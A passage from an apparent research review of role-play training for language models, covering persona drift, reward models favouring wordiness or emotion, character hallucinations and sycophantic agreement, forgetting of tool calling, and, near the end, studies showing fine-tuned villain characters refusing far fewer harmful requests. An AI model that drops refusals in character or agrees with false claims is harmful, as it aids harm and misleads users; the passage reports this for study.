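The closest evidence to a turn-by-turn measurement suggests that personas fade rather than intensify. *Stable Personas* (2026) had observers rate how intensely models expressed a persona at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. Ratings fell by 3.50 points for high-intensity personas, more than the standard deviation at turn 6 (2.49), and by 2.40 for moderate ones. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed. Among moderate personas, GPT-5.1's ratings fell most, while Gemini's rose slightly. Ratings of high-intensity personas also became more spread out, so the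 performance may have grown in some conversations even though the average fell.

In the best-known case of growing extravagance, the models had no assigned character. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, the conversations usually drifted into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. In Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic communication. According to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, most had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness within 30 turns, often with Sanskrit and emoji.

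Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to repeatedly copying an AI image until it becomes a caricature. It proposes that each copy of the model returns a slightly stronger version of what it received. If every message were 2% more emotive than the one before, the conversation would be $1.02^{50}$, or about 2.7, times as emotive after fifty steps, even though no single reply would look like a sudden change.

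This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it fits self-play best because a human user can interrupt the loop with a practical question, such as one about a bandage. In Ko and Geiping's debates, each model settled into its own style. They measured how far the models' replies moved apart, which is different from how exaggerated the replies became.

### Rewards for surface cues

Role-play training could add to these tendencies if it rewards the appearance of good acting. Du and colleagues, who built HER, warn that a model can get high rewards through wordiness or sentiment words without making better decisions for the character. They give this as a reason to design the reward model carefully, but don't report an experiment in which it happened.

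They did measure a different shortcut, in the reward model itself. When the model compares two replies on each principle, the results should often be mixed, because one reply may be more expressive and the other more responsive to the user. After training on unbalanced examples, the model gave mixed results in only 6.2% of comparisons, down from 18.0% at the start. In almost all the rest, it rated the same reply better on every principle. With balanced examples, the rate of mixed results stayed near 70%, and accuracy on a test set was 74.0%, compared with 69.9% with unbalanced examples.

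Such a judge could encourage melodrama. Marrow's outburst at round 90 might deserve to win on emotional expression and lose on answering the sailor, but a reward model that no longer weighs principles separately might let it win on both. This last step is an inference, since Du and colleagues did not check whether the unbalanced reward model preferred emotional replies.

Two other details suggest that the risk is real. Emotional expression was one of the largest categories among the candidate principles, so expressiveness was a substantial part of what the reward model was trained to detect. The model-generated training labels also differed from human experts' judgments mainly on subtle emotion and matters of taste, such as emotional intensity and verbosity, so the labels were least certain on how much emotion is too much.

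Developers can at least avoid wordiness. Du and colleagues included pairs of replies with contrasting lengths to keep the reward model from simply preferring the longer one, and both MiniMax and Kuaishou trained their models to be brief.

### Collapse into one layout

Training can also make a model repeat one successful form. A HER reply combines thoughts, actions and speech, and about 75% of replies originally followed the same pattern: a thought, an action, then speech. Du and colleagues used a language model to rearrange the training text into more varied layouts, which reduced that pattern's share to 2.5%. They then compared a training run that collapsed with one that kept its variety.

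| Measure | Collapsed run | Diversified run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies with the most common layout | 96.1% | 49.2% |
| Number of different layouts | 4 | 21 |
| Entropy of layouts, in bits | 0.28 | 2.15 |
| Distinct two-word sequences, as a share of all | 43.3% | 42.6% |

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the layout of the next reply:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of replies with layout $i$. The entropy is 0 if every reply has the same layout and 2 bits if four layouts are equally common. In the collapsed run, the dominant layout contributes $-0.961 \log_2 0.961$, or about 0.06. If the other three shared the remaining 3.9% equally, they would add 0.24, for a total of 0.30. The actual entropy is slightly lower, at 0.28, because those three layouts were not equally common.

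Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely layouts that would have the same variety. This number was 1.2 for the collapsed run and 4.4 for the diversified run. The collapse was fast, with one layout passing 90% by step 28 of training.

A model in this state could easily seem theatrical. If the dominant layout includes an action, Marrow clutches, taps or stares at something before saying even "Aye, dry." By round 90 the sailor has seen about ninety of these gestures, and the mannerism may seem to have grown stronger even though it hasn't changed.

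However, Du and colleagues measured the order of the parts, not how dramatic they were. Wording was almost equally varied in both runs, so the collapse did not spread to vocabulary. The samples also came from successive steps of training, so they do not show how a finished model changes during a conversation.

### Skewed data and overfitting

A model can learn an exaggerated manner because its training examples contain too much of it. MiniMax's character prompts, for example, had a surplus of "Domineering CEOs", which the company expected to make the model aggressive in general. Marrow's sheet calls for a gruff doctor, and a model trained on too many bullying executives might add the shouting and threats unprompted. MiniMax doesn't say that it trained and tested such a model, so the effect on behaviour is a prediction.

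Feedback can be skewed toward dramatic moments too. MiniMax found that users press the "regenerate" button mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession. If its annotators also give most of their feedback at these points, the preference training data will cover emotional peaks well and the quiet stretches between them poorly. A model could then learn to write every reply as an emotional peak, though MiniMax does not report seeing this.

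Too much training makes any skew worse. According to MiniMax, preference training for role-play often overfits by the second epoch, or second full pass through the data. An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its examples instead of a preference that carries over to new conversations.

Overfitting does not necessarily make a model theatrical. MiniMax describes models converging on a few "safe" patterns, which could be dull ones. It also says it found and corrected these problems, so they show how role-play training can go wrong but are weak evidence about the released M2-her.

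### Theatrical style without role-play training

Lu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose model can become theatrical without any change to its training. They pushed models away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. When Qwen was playing a debugger and had to give its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After a moderate push, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After a stronger push, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed to the god of the code.

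At the extreme, Llama and Gemma turned to mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often invented a human life story. "Dramatic" was among the traits that pointed most clearly away from the assistant. The theatrical style is therefore already present in general-purpose models, and role-play training would only have to make it easier to reach.

Researchers could test that idea by giving HER and its base model, Qwen3-32B, the same character and comparing their positions on the axis at rounds 1, 50 and 100. Qwen3-32B is one of the models in which Lu and colleagues located the axis. If HER started further from the assistant end, role-play training would be a likely cause. If HER also kept moving while Qwen3-32B did not, that would be the first direct evidence that such training makes theatrical drift worse.

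No published study appears to have compared exaggeration in the two kinds of model round by round. The closest is MiniMax's informal description of writing styles on its own benchmark. MiniMax credits Gemini with a rich vocabulary and ByteDance's Doubao with vivid expression, and calls M2-her "plain and natural". That is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues reported, although elsewhere in the article MiniMax promises "richer, more vivid prose" from M2-her. Counting gestures, exclamation marks and unanswered questions in the early and late parts of M2-her's public 100-turn dialogues would be an easy way to start settling the question.

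## Invented facts and knowledge the character should not have

The hallucinations reported for M2-her could have been of several kinds, because character hallucination covers different errors. A model can be good at avoiding one kind while often making another.

### Four errors and how they arise

Suppose Silas Marrow makes four mistakes in one conversation with the sailor.

| Error | Situation | Marrow's reply | The problem |
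|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the character sheet | The sailor asks how he copes with the cold | "Two bells. Wool gloves. Saved all ten fingers." | The sheet gives him eight |
| Using outside knowledge | The sailor's cut has turned green | "Three bells. Germs got in. I'll boil the needle next time." | Doctors did not accept the germ theory of disease until well after 1851 |
| Inventing shared history | The sailor knocks at the cabin door | "Five bells. You. I set your leg in Lisbon." | Neither the sheet nor the conversation mentions Lisbon or a broken leg |
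| Accepting a false claim | The sailor says Marrow promised him a bottle on Sunday | "Seven bells. Aye, so I did." | Marrow made no such promise |

The mistake about the fingers can happen when the sheet loses influence as a conversation gets longer. The model then defaults to what is typical in its training text, where nearly everyone has ten fingers.

The model's knowledge of germs comes from pretraining, when it learns from a huge body of text. Telling the model that it is a doctor in 1851 doesn't remove what it knows about modern medicine, so every reply has to leave that knowledge out. Other kinds of knowledge can slip in too. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) divides a character's memories into types such as events, relationships and attitudes. Marrow might remember a friend from another novel, for example, or have an opinion about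 a political movement that didn't exist yet. *TimeChara* (2024) tests characters at one point in their story, so it also covers knowledge of their own later lives. If a game showed Marrow as a young man, before Archangel, it would be a mistake for him to have eight fingers.

The model invents details like Lisbon because few character sheets explain how the character knows the user, and it has to write something when the sailor walks in. Invention is not always a fault. If the sailor asks for the name of Marrow's mother, making one up is more natural than refusing to answer. An invented detail becomes an error when it conflicts with the sheet or with the user's own account of the past, or when the model later forgets it.

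The promise reflects sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. In role-play, agreeing also keeps the story moving, and the model has to distinguish a user who is adding to the story from one who has made a mistake about it. In an example from *FURINA* (2025), a role-play benchmark, a user tells Harry Potter, who was in Gryffindor, how surprising it is that he was in Hufflepuff. The mistaken reply thanks the user and talks about living up to Hufflepuff's values.

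Later replies can build on any of these errors, so by round 90 Marrow may be describing the house in Lisbon where he set the leg.

### Answering what the character cannot know

*Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) measured leaks of outside knowledge in replies to single messages. Its RPEval benchmark includes 241 questions that the character should be unable to answer, and a program checks the replies for forbidden knowledge. GPT-4o passed only 14 of them (5.81%), compared with 59.75% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48.13% for the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. All three models date from 2024.

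In one example, GPT-4o played a monk in a remote Russian monastery in 1125, and a visitor asked who had directed the film *Inception*. The monk said the matter was far beyond their time, then named Christopher Nolan. GPT-4o's score was so low that the researchers suspected a fault in the test, but they read the replies and confirmed that it often just answered the question. Llama's higher score does not necessarily mean it played the character better, because it may not have known some of the answers.

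The monk's reply suggests that GPT-4o detected the limit but didn't follow it. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is common with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. For example, a model playing Shakespeare had to say whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, it got a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play, with "I cannot answer that question" as one of the options. The "gap" is the share of cases in which the model correctly said that the character didn't know, but still answered the multiple-choice question instead of declining.

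| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined to answer | Gap, modern inventions | Gap, people from other stories or times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

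When the two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognised a limit on the character's knowledge, they rarely ignored it for modern inventions but often did for people from other stories or times. The form of the questions may partly explain this. Asking Shakespeare what he does when his smartphone battery dies is plainly absurd, whereas the question about chess lessons reads like ordinary trivia. The instructions told the model to select the "correct answer" as well as the one the character would most likely give, which may have encouraged it to treat the test as a quiz.

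To find out whether the models were drawing on real knowledge, Han and colleagues asked the same question again with the model playing Beth Harmon herself. They then calculated

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{N(\text{limit recognised, true fact given, knowledge confirmed})}{N(\text{limit recognised, true fact given})}$$

where $N$ counts the cases that meet the conditions. The rate was 98.3% for GPT-5.5 (510 of 519) and 78.3% for GPT-4o (47 of 60). The formula leaves out wrong answers, which makes the two models look more alike than they are. GPT-5.5 gave the true fact in 519 of about 640 gap cases, but GPT-4o did so in only 60 of about 570. GPT-5.5 was mostly leaking knowledge, while GPT-4o was mostly choosing false answers about people the character had never heard of.

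A model can withhold what its character shouldn't know and still invent an answer. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) scores these two behaviors separately, using questions the character should not be able to answer, such as ones about later events in the plot. With a basic persona prompt in English, Qwen3-8B scored 8.85 out of 10 for not giving the forbidden answer, but only 6.63 for responding suitably, by showing uncertainty, refusing or speculating within reason rather than confidently inventing an answer. A more structured prompt, which told the model to stay within what the character could know, raised the score for suitable responses to 6.92 in English but lowered it from 7.36 to 7.07 in Chinese.

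### Famous characters and invented ones

If the problem is knowledge from pretraining, a famous character should be harder to play accurately in some ways, because the model has more knowledge to leave out. Han and colleagues found some support for this. The average gap was 50 to 59% for characters from English-speaking countries and Spain, and about 39% for those from Korea and Indonesia, who probably appear less often in training data, but the differences between models were large.

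A famous character also has an advantage, since the model can fill gaps in the character sheet with facts from the books. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 known characters with 102 new ones, using the same detailed template for both. Across five open models, the difference in single-reply interviews was at most 0.07 on a five-point scale. In 18-turn scenes, the new characters scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher out of 100, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Morality made a much larger difference, with immoral characters scoring 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than moral ones in the scenes.

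These results may not apply to characters that users write themselves. Language models wrote the new characters, whose descriptions averaged 551 words and about 135 separate facts. A user's description may be three lines long, which leaves far more for the model to invent.

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, instead kept the famous characters but hid their names. They replaced each name, such as "Harry Potter", with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then restored it before scoring. On a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters and a scale from 1 to 5, the average character consistency score fell significantly for GPT-4o, from 2.88 to 2.79. It fell only from 3.25 to 3.23 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and did not fall for Llama 3.1 405B. In a second benchmark, a model judge more often preferred the replies written with the name.

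Peng and Chen conclude that earlier tests partly rewarded models for remembering famous characters. That seems right, but hiding the character's name had very little effect on invented facts. The separate score for knowledge hallucination changed by about 0.05 points or less, and no model got significantly worse. The test may also underestimate how much models rely on memory, because Ron and Hermione are still in the description and models may recognize the character from them.

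Developers can use the character sheet to give a model some of the information it would otherwise get from the character's name. Peng and Chen had GPT-4o infer a personality type for each anonymous character and added it to the prompt. GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 2.80 to 2.98, but Llama's did not improve.

### Believing friends and doubting enemies

In *SHARP*, Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied agreement with false claims by varying the speaker. They took 1,153 statements from a database of everyday knowledge and made half of them false. Other characters from the same story then asked the protagonist to agree with each claim. Harry Potter, for instance, might hear the same claim from his friend Ron and his enemy Malfoy.

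The five role-play models that Kong and colleagues tested often judged claims by who made them rather than by whether they were true. Kong and colleagues call this interactive hallucination. In English, the models accepted false claims 8.7 percentage points more often from friends than from enemies, and rejected true claims 14.3 points more often from enemies than from friends. In Chinese, the differences were 15.7 and 12.9 points, respectively.

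They regard it as partly good acting, since people do trust their friends. Marrow might reasonably believe the first mate about the weather and doubt a rival who says the same thing. But if he confirms a promise he never made, he changes the plot. The test used claims about subjects like biology and chemistry, not events in the story, so it does not show how often a character would accept a false memory. If the pattern carries over to story events, companion apps are at particular risk, because their users usually play somebody the character likes.

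### Does role-play training reduce the errors?

Kong and colleagues also tested the models that the role-play models were built on. The table shows clear errors, where a model agreed with a false claim or rejected a true one, and leaves out noncommittal answers.

| Starting model | Role-play model | Language | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | CharacterGLM | Chinese | 7.7% | 18.3% |
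| ChatGLM2 | ChatHaruhi | Chinese | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| ChatGLM2 | ChatHaruhi | English | 4.9% | 19.1% |
| LLaMA | Character-LLM | English | 16.3% | 13.3% |
| LLaMA 2 | Neeko | English | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| LLaMA 2 | Pygmalion | English | 23.9% | 12.8% |

Their paper says that errors generally increased after training, with Pygmalion as the exception, but its table is more evenly divided. Errors increased in all three comparisons based on ChatGLM and decreased in all three based on LLaMA. The decreases also involved a trade-off. Training reduced the share of false claims that Character-LLM failed to reject from 95% to 41%, but raised the share of true claims it failed to accept from 19% to 67%. These are small, old models, and some also used retrieved dialogue or examples, so training was not the only difference.

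*FURINA* allows a comparison between larger models on 20 test characters, half of them established and half invented. A model judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4.1 twice, with the order of the two replies swapped the second time. A second model reads the judge's explanations and counts a hallucination only if the judge pointed one out both times. Hallucinations are conflicts with the prompt or the conversation for invented characters, and errors about the character's known world for established ones.

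Role-play training made no measurable difference in this comparison. On invented characters, the role-play model CoSER-70B had an error rate of 2.58%, compared with 3.07% for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B. On established characters, the rates were 3.90% and 3.15%. The percentages fit totals of 619 test replies for invented characters and 539 for established ones, which would mean that CoSER-70B made three fewer errors on invented characters and four more on established ones.

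Training can help when it targets a specific error. Shao and colleagues found that a few "protective" scenes taught their models to feign ignorance even about topics the scenes did not cover. Abdulhai and colleagues used training to stop their chat partner from getting its own life story wrong. A model trained only on ordinary character dialogue is less likely to improve, because the characters in its examples are rarely asked about things they should not know, such as smartphones.

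Training on characters doesn't seem to improve a model's general understanding of them. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether models could identify which character was speaking. ByteDance's character versions of its Doubao models did no better than the models they were based on, and sometimes did worse.

### Thinking before replying

*FURINA* found that all three sizes of Qwen3 hallucinated more often when they reasoned before writing. Each cell shows the hallucination rate without this reasoning, then with it.

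| Model | Invented, English | Established, English | Invented, Chinese | Established, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.9% → 6.3% | 6.9% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 8.2% | 5.3% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.5% → 8.7% | 6.7% → 13.7% | 5.1% → 7.0% | 3.3% → 9.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.0% → 11.5% | 6.3% → 13.2% | 6.2% → 8.1% | 5.8% → 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% → 3.4% | 3.7% → 3.9% | 3.8% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 2.4% |

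Thinking also improved overall role-play quality. Qwen3-32B's score in English rose from 14.8 to 27.3 out of 100, and the gain was larger for established characters than for invented ones. The benchmark's researchers suggest that reasoning makes a model rely more on what it already knows about a character than on the details in the prompt. More ambitious replies also contain more claims that can be wrong.

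Thinking does not always increase the error rate. With thinking, Claude's error rate fell by almost half in Chinese and rose only slightly in English. How a model learned to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons. HER's plans, for example, check the character sheet rather than search for the most impressive reply.

GPT-4o had some of the lowest rates in *FURINA*, between 0.5% and 2.0%, despite its very poor score on RPEval. *FURINA*'s simulated characters mostly ask about things the test character should know, while RPEval asks about things the character can't know. A model that answers every question correctly will therefore do well on *FURINA* and badly on RPEval. GPT-4o also received low marks for overall role-play in *FURINA*, so its low rates may partly reflect cautious replies.

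### Errors late in a conversation

Almost none of these measurements come from late in a conversation. RPEval, *CHARM* and *SHARP* use isolated questions or claims, *FURINA* has about five test replies per dialogue, and Peng and Chen scored single replies to a supplied history.

Jun and colleagues compared scenes of 6, 12, 18 and 24 turns with three models. The models played known characters worse as the scenes grew longer, while their portrayals of new characters held steady and often improved. In Qwen3-8B, they also found that attention to the dialogue history, adjusted for its length, fell by half between 6 and 24 turns, and that the model relied more on the reply it was writing, especially for known characters. They believe the model's memory of a famous character increasingly competes with the description in the prompt. But the scores measure general quality, so they don't show that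 the models invented more facts.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that general-purpose models' answers about their characters got worse as conversations went on. This is still the best evidence on errors late in a conversation, though the test did not separate invented facts from knowledge the character should not have.

A small experiment by Han and colleagues suggests how one answer could affect later ones. GPT-4o declined only 10.4% of the multiple-choice questions about people from other stories or times when it answered them in a fresh conversation, but 80.6% when it had just said in the same conversation that its character didn't know the person. They caution that the model may simply have been staying consistent with its previous answer.

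In a long conversation, that consistency could help or hurt the portrayal. An early reply in which Marrow is baffled by the word "germs" would help keep him in 1851, while an early lecture on bacteria would make another more likely. A developer could therefore include a baffled reply in the sample dialogue. The experiment covered only one question and its follow-up, so it is unknown how many rounds the benefit would last.

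## What role-play training does to formats, tool use and safety

Role-play training changes weights that a model also uses to call software tools, follow formatting rules and refuse harmful requests, so it can damage these abilities while improving how the model plays a character. A game built around Silas Marrow may need all three abilities as much at round 90 as at round 1.

### Catastrophic forgetting

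Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on a narrow kind of text overwrites abilities that a network learned earlier. A language model has no separate compartment for each ability. Every step of role-play training moves all the trainable weights slightly, in whatever direction makes the current examples more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{role}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L_{\text{role}}$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the role-play examples. For a small step, the loss on a different task, such as calling tools, changes by about

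$$\Delta L_{\text{tool}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{tool}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{role}}$$

If the gradients of the role-play and tool-calling losses point in similar directions, role-play training also improves tool calling. If they point in opposite directions, each training step makes tool calling worse, and the role-play loss doesn't measure this. Adding general examples to the training data includes their loss in the total, which counteracts the change.

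Tags and tool calls are especially easy to break because they have to be exact. If a call takes 30 tokens and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole call succeeds about 97% of the time. At 98% per token, it succeeds only about 55% of the time. A multiple-choice test can miss this change because the model passes as long as the right letter stays the most likely one. Role-play dialogues may also lack situations that come up in tool use, such as a message that needs two calls at once.

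### What KuaiRP lost

Kuaishou wants its game characters to act as well as talk, so it tested tool calling after each stage of training. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that gives a model descriptions of software functions and checks whether it calls the right ones correctly. The last two columns show the scores after distillation, which Kuaishou used to repair the model's tool calling.

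| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After RL | Distillation, stage 1 | Distillation, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 24.83 | 12.53 | 12.55 | 24.83 | 24.78 |
| One function available, one call needed | 75.83 | 71.92 | 71.33 | 75.17 | 74.75 |
| Several functions available, one call needed | 95.50 | 94.50 | 96.00 | 95.50 | 95.00 |
| One function available, several calls needed | 93.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.00 | 93.50 |
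| Several functions available, several calls needed | 89.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 84.50 | 83.50 |
| No suitable function, no call needed | 79.69 | 8.96 | 9.00 | 81.64 | 81.62 |

After SFT, the model could still choose a function and fill in its arguments almost as well as before, but it could no longer make several calls at once or avoid calling a function when none was needed.

In Marrow's game, the sailor might ask him to light the lamp and bar the door, which takes two function calls. The trained model would almost never make both correctly. If the sailor only remarked on the weather, and the only available function was for handing over an item from the medicine chest, the model would probably call it anyway, and Marrow would give away the laudanum he is supposed to guard.

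Kuaishou's training dialogues included tool calls because its simulated users sometimes asked for them. The company doesn't say how many calls each example contained, but if most had only one, that would explain this pattern. RL didn't change the scores, which is expected because its reward checked only markup, length and repetition.

The overall scores are low even for the original model because of how the benchmark weights its parts. Each overall score equals a tenth of the sum of three results: the average of the four calling tests in the table, the average from a similar set of real users' requests, and the test with no suitable function. For the original model, that is

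$$0.1 \times (88.33 + 80.24 + 79.69) = 24.83$$

The other 70% of the weight is for multi-turn conversations and longer agent tasks, which added nothing to any of the scores, presumably because Kuaishou didn't run them. The results therefore don't show whether KuaiRP, even after its repair, can still use tools correctly late in a long conversation.

### Teaching the original model again

Kuaishou did not mend the damaged model. It went back to the original Qwen3-8B, whose tool use was intact, and used the role-play model as its teacher. The method, on-policy distillation, trains a student model on the teacher's assessment of the student's own writing:

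1. The student reads a prompt and writes a reply.
2. The teacher reads the same prompt and reply, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point.
3. The software compares the two models' probabilities and gives each token a reward.
4. Training makes tokens with negative rewards less likely.

The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \log \frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

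where $q_t$ is the probability that the teacher gives the token and $p_t$ is the probability that the student gives it, both based on the prompt and the reply so far. If both models give a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is zero and the student barely changes. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the reward is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. When the student begins Marrow's reply with "I'm so sorry", for example, a teacher that knows the character would rate those words as unlikely, and training would discourage them.

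This method changes the student less than SFT does because it mostly leaves the student unchanged where it already agrees with the teacher. The resulting model scored 24.83 for tool calling, the same as the original. On characters from Kuaishou's target game, it scored 90.1 for consistency, compared with 90.6 for the teacher.

However, most of the teacher's knowledge of the game world did not transfer to the student. The original model answered 1.9% of questions about that world correctly, and SFT raised this to 38.1%, but the figure was only 9.5% after the first stage of distillation. The student is rewarded only for text it produces, so if it has never learned the name of a harbour, it won't write that name and the training can't reinforce it.

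The second stage uses only prompts related to the game world and shows the student what the teacher would have written instead. At each token, the teacher supplies its 64 most likely choices, and training reduces the student's divergence from them:

$$d_t = \sum_{v \in \text{top 64}} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $q_t(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to choice $v$.

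The student still writes the text that both models read, which creates a new problem. If it goes wrong early in a reply, the teacher has to continue a sentence it would never have started, and its suggestions become unreliable. Kuaishou therefore reduces the weight of the teaching as the disagreement adds up:

$$w_t = \max\left(0.05,\ e^{-0.1\sum_{j<t} d_j}\right)$$

The sum includes only positive divergences from earlier tokens. A reply on which the models agree keeps a weight of 1 throughout. The weight falls to 0.37 once the divergences add up to 10, and reaches its minimum of 0.05 at about 30. The software then divides each weight by the average weight in the batch.

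After this stage, the model answered 32.9% of the world questions correctly, keeping about 86% of the gain from SFT, and its tool-calling score was 24.78. Its score for choosing among several functions and making several calls was still 5.5 points below the original.

The decaying weight doesn't explain the recovery in tool use, which happened in the first stage. Its effect on world knowledge is also doubtful. Kuaishou says world knowledge recovered once it introduced the decay, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.86% with and without it. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 17.1% to 20.0%. The decay may have helped with the target game's characters, where the 8-billion-parameter model's consistency rose from 90.0 to 92.1, but the standard deviations over five runs were 2.1 and 1.5.

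A developer who doesn't need a particular game world may gain little from this training except less repetition. On general characters, the diversity score rose from 80.9 in the original model to 95.2 in the final one, while consistency rose only from 85.3 to 86.1 and memory fell slightly from 79.5 to 79.0.

### Why other role-play models seem to lose less

*RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the Assistant Axis) found much less forgetting. It compared role-play models with the models they started from on nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. It reports that only Peach-9B-Roleplay lost general ability, by an average of 2.46 points, although one of the team's own models also dropped by 0.33.

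These results look better than they might because the researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B without assistant training. SFT on their role-play data raised Llama's average by 4.08 points, about a third of the 11.82 points that Meta's ordinary assistant version gained over the same starting point. On instructions that a program can check, the role-play model scored 42.1% and Meta's assistant scored 57.7%.

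An average over nine benchmarks can also hide a loss that matters for role-play. Humanish-Llama, a role-play model built on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, had a general average 0.68 points higher than the assistant's and scored only 2.5 points lower on checkable instructions. Lu and colleagues also asked models to answer in character while obeying an extra rule, such as using three bullet points or placing a marker before and after the answer. Humanish-Llama followed the rule 19.6% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the assistant.

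Role-play training therefore seems to have made this model much worse at following formats in character, though it can still follow them in general. This result is the closest parallel to M2-her's missing tags in the external-memory test, but it comes from a single model.

The researchers' own models followed these rules 53 to 59% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Further training on preferred and rejected replies raised this to 79 to 80%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. The test rules resembled those in the training data, which probably helped. Still, the result shows a small model can learn to keep both a character and a format if its training examples contain both.

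In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) changed a model's behaviour far more, without much effect on its general scores. They wrote nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with ordinary ethical expectations. In one, a community leader whose assigned values favour personal gain must choose between treating residents fairly and giving in to a powerful resident who could help her career.

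General-purpose models often decided against the character's values. Of 17 models, GPT-4.1 followed those values most often, in 59% of dilemmas, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, in 13%. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 7B on examples of decisions that fit the role. Afterward, it followed the character's values in 80 to 89% of dilemmas, up from 6 to 15%, depending on the type of role.

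Scores on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness changed by between −3.3 and +2.7 points across the two trained models. Training can greatly change how a character behaves without causing broad forgetting, at least on tests like these.

| Study | Weights trained | General examples in the data | Abilities tested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRP | All | None reported | Tool calling | Overall score halved |
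| *RoleMRC*'s own models | All | Half of the SFT data | Knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, instructions | −0.3 to +4.1 points after SFT |
| *RoleCDE* | A small added set (LoRA) | None reported | Knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness | −3.3 to +2.7 points |

LoRA limits how much training can change a model. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the setting that Lai and colleagues used trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kuaishou says that LoRA protects general abilities, but it published no tool-calling scores for the LoRA version it rejected.

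General examples also offer protection, and in *AdaMARP* they slightly improved the role-play. But the choice of test may explain as much as either difference. Neither *RoleMRC* nor *RoleCDE* tested tool calls, and KuaiRP would have looked almost unharmed on a benchmark that required only one tool call at a time.

No one has varied these factors separately. Kuaishou could train three copies of the same model on the company's dialogues, updating all the weights in the first, using LoRA in the second, and updating all the weights in the third with general examples as half the data. Running the tool tests on each copy would show which method protects tool use and how much game knowledge the model loses as a result.

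### Refusing harmful requests

Role-play training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on dialogue for a different character. They tested the models on a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of them, while the trained models refused 74.8% on average.

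Refusal rates varied widely around the average, depending on the character. The model trained as Queen Catherine refused 94.0% of requests and the one trained as Stephen Hawking 88.9%. The Gaston model refused 44.7%, and the model of Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, only 23.5%. In learning to talk like Krueger, the model apparently also learned some of his willingness to help with harm.

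The judge checked only whether a reply explicitly rejected the request, so a villain who boasted or changed the subject without giving useful help would count as a failure in these figures. The study also reports no refusal rate for the same characters played from an ordinary role-play prompt, so it can't show that training is riskier than prompting. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that prompted personas also answered more harmful questions at first, then refused more often as the character faded. If a trained character fades less, its weaker refusals might last longer, but Zhao and colleagues did not test long conversations.

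Their remedy, SaRFT, looks for the training examples most likely to weaken safety. It gives the original model two prompts, one describing the character and one that also tells it to ignore moral and legal limits. For each example reply, it calculates

$$s_{\text{role}} = \log\frac{P_{\text{role}}}{P_0}, \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log\frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_0}$$

where $P_{\text{role}}$ and $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities of the reply under the two prompts, and $P_0$ is its probability with neither. SaRFT flags the example if $s_{\text{unsafe}}$ is higher. Because $P_0$ appears in both scores, this simply means that the unsafe version would be more likely to write the reply than the ordinary character would.

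The model still trains on every example, but the loss has a second term:

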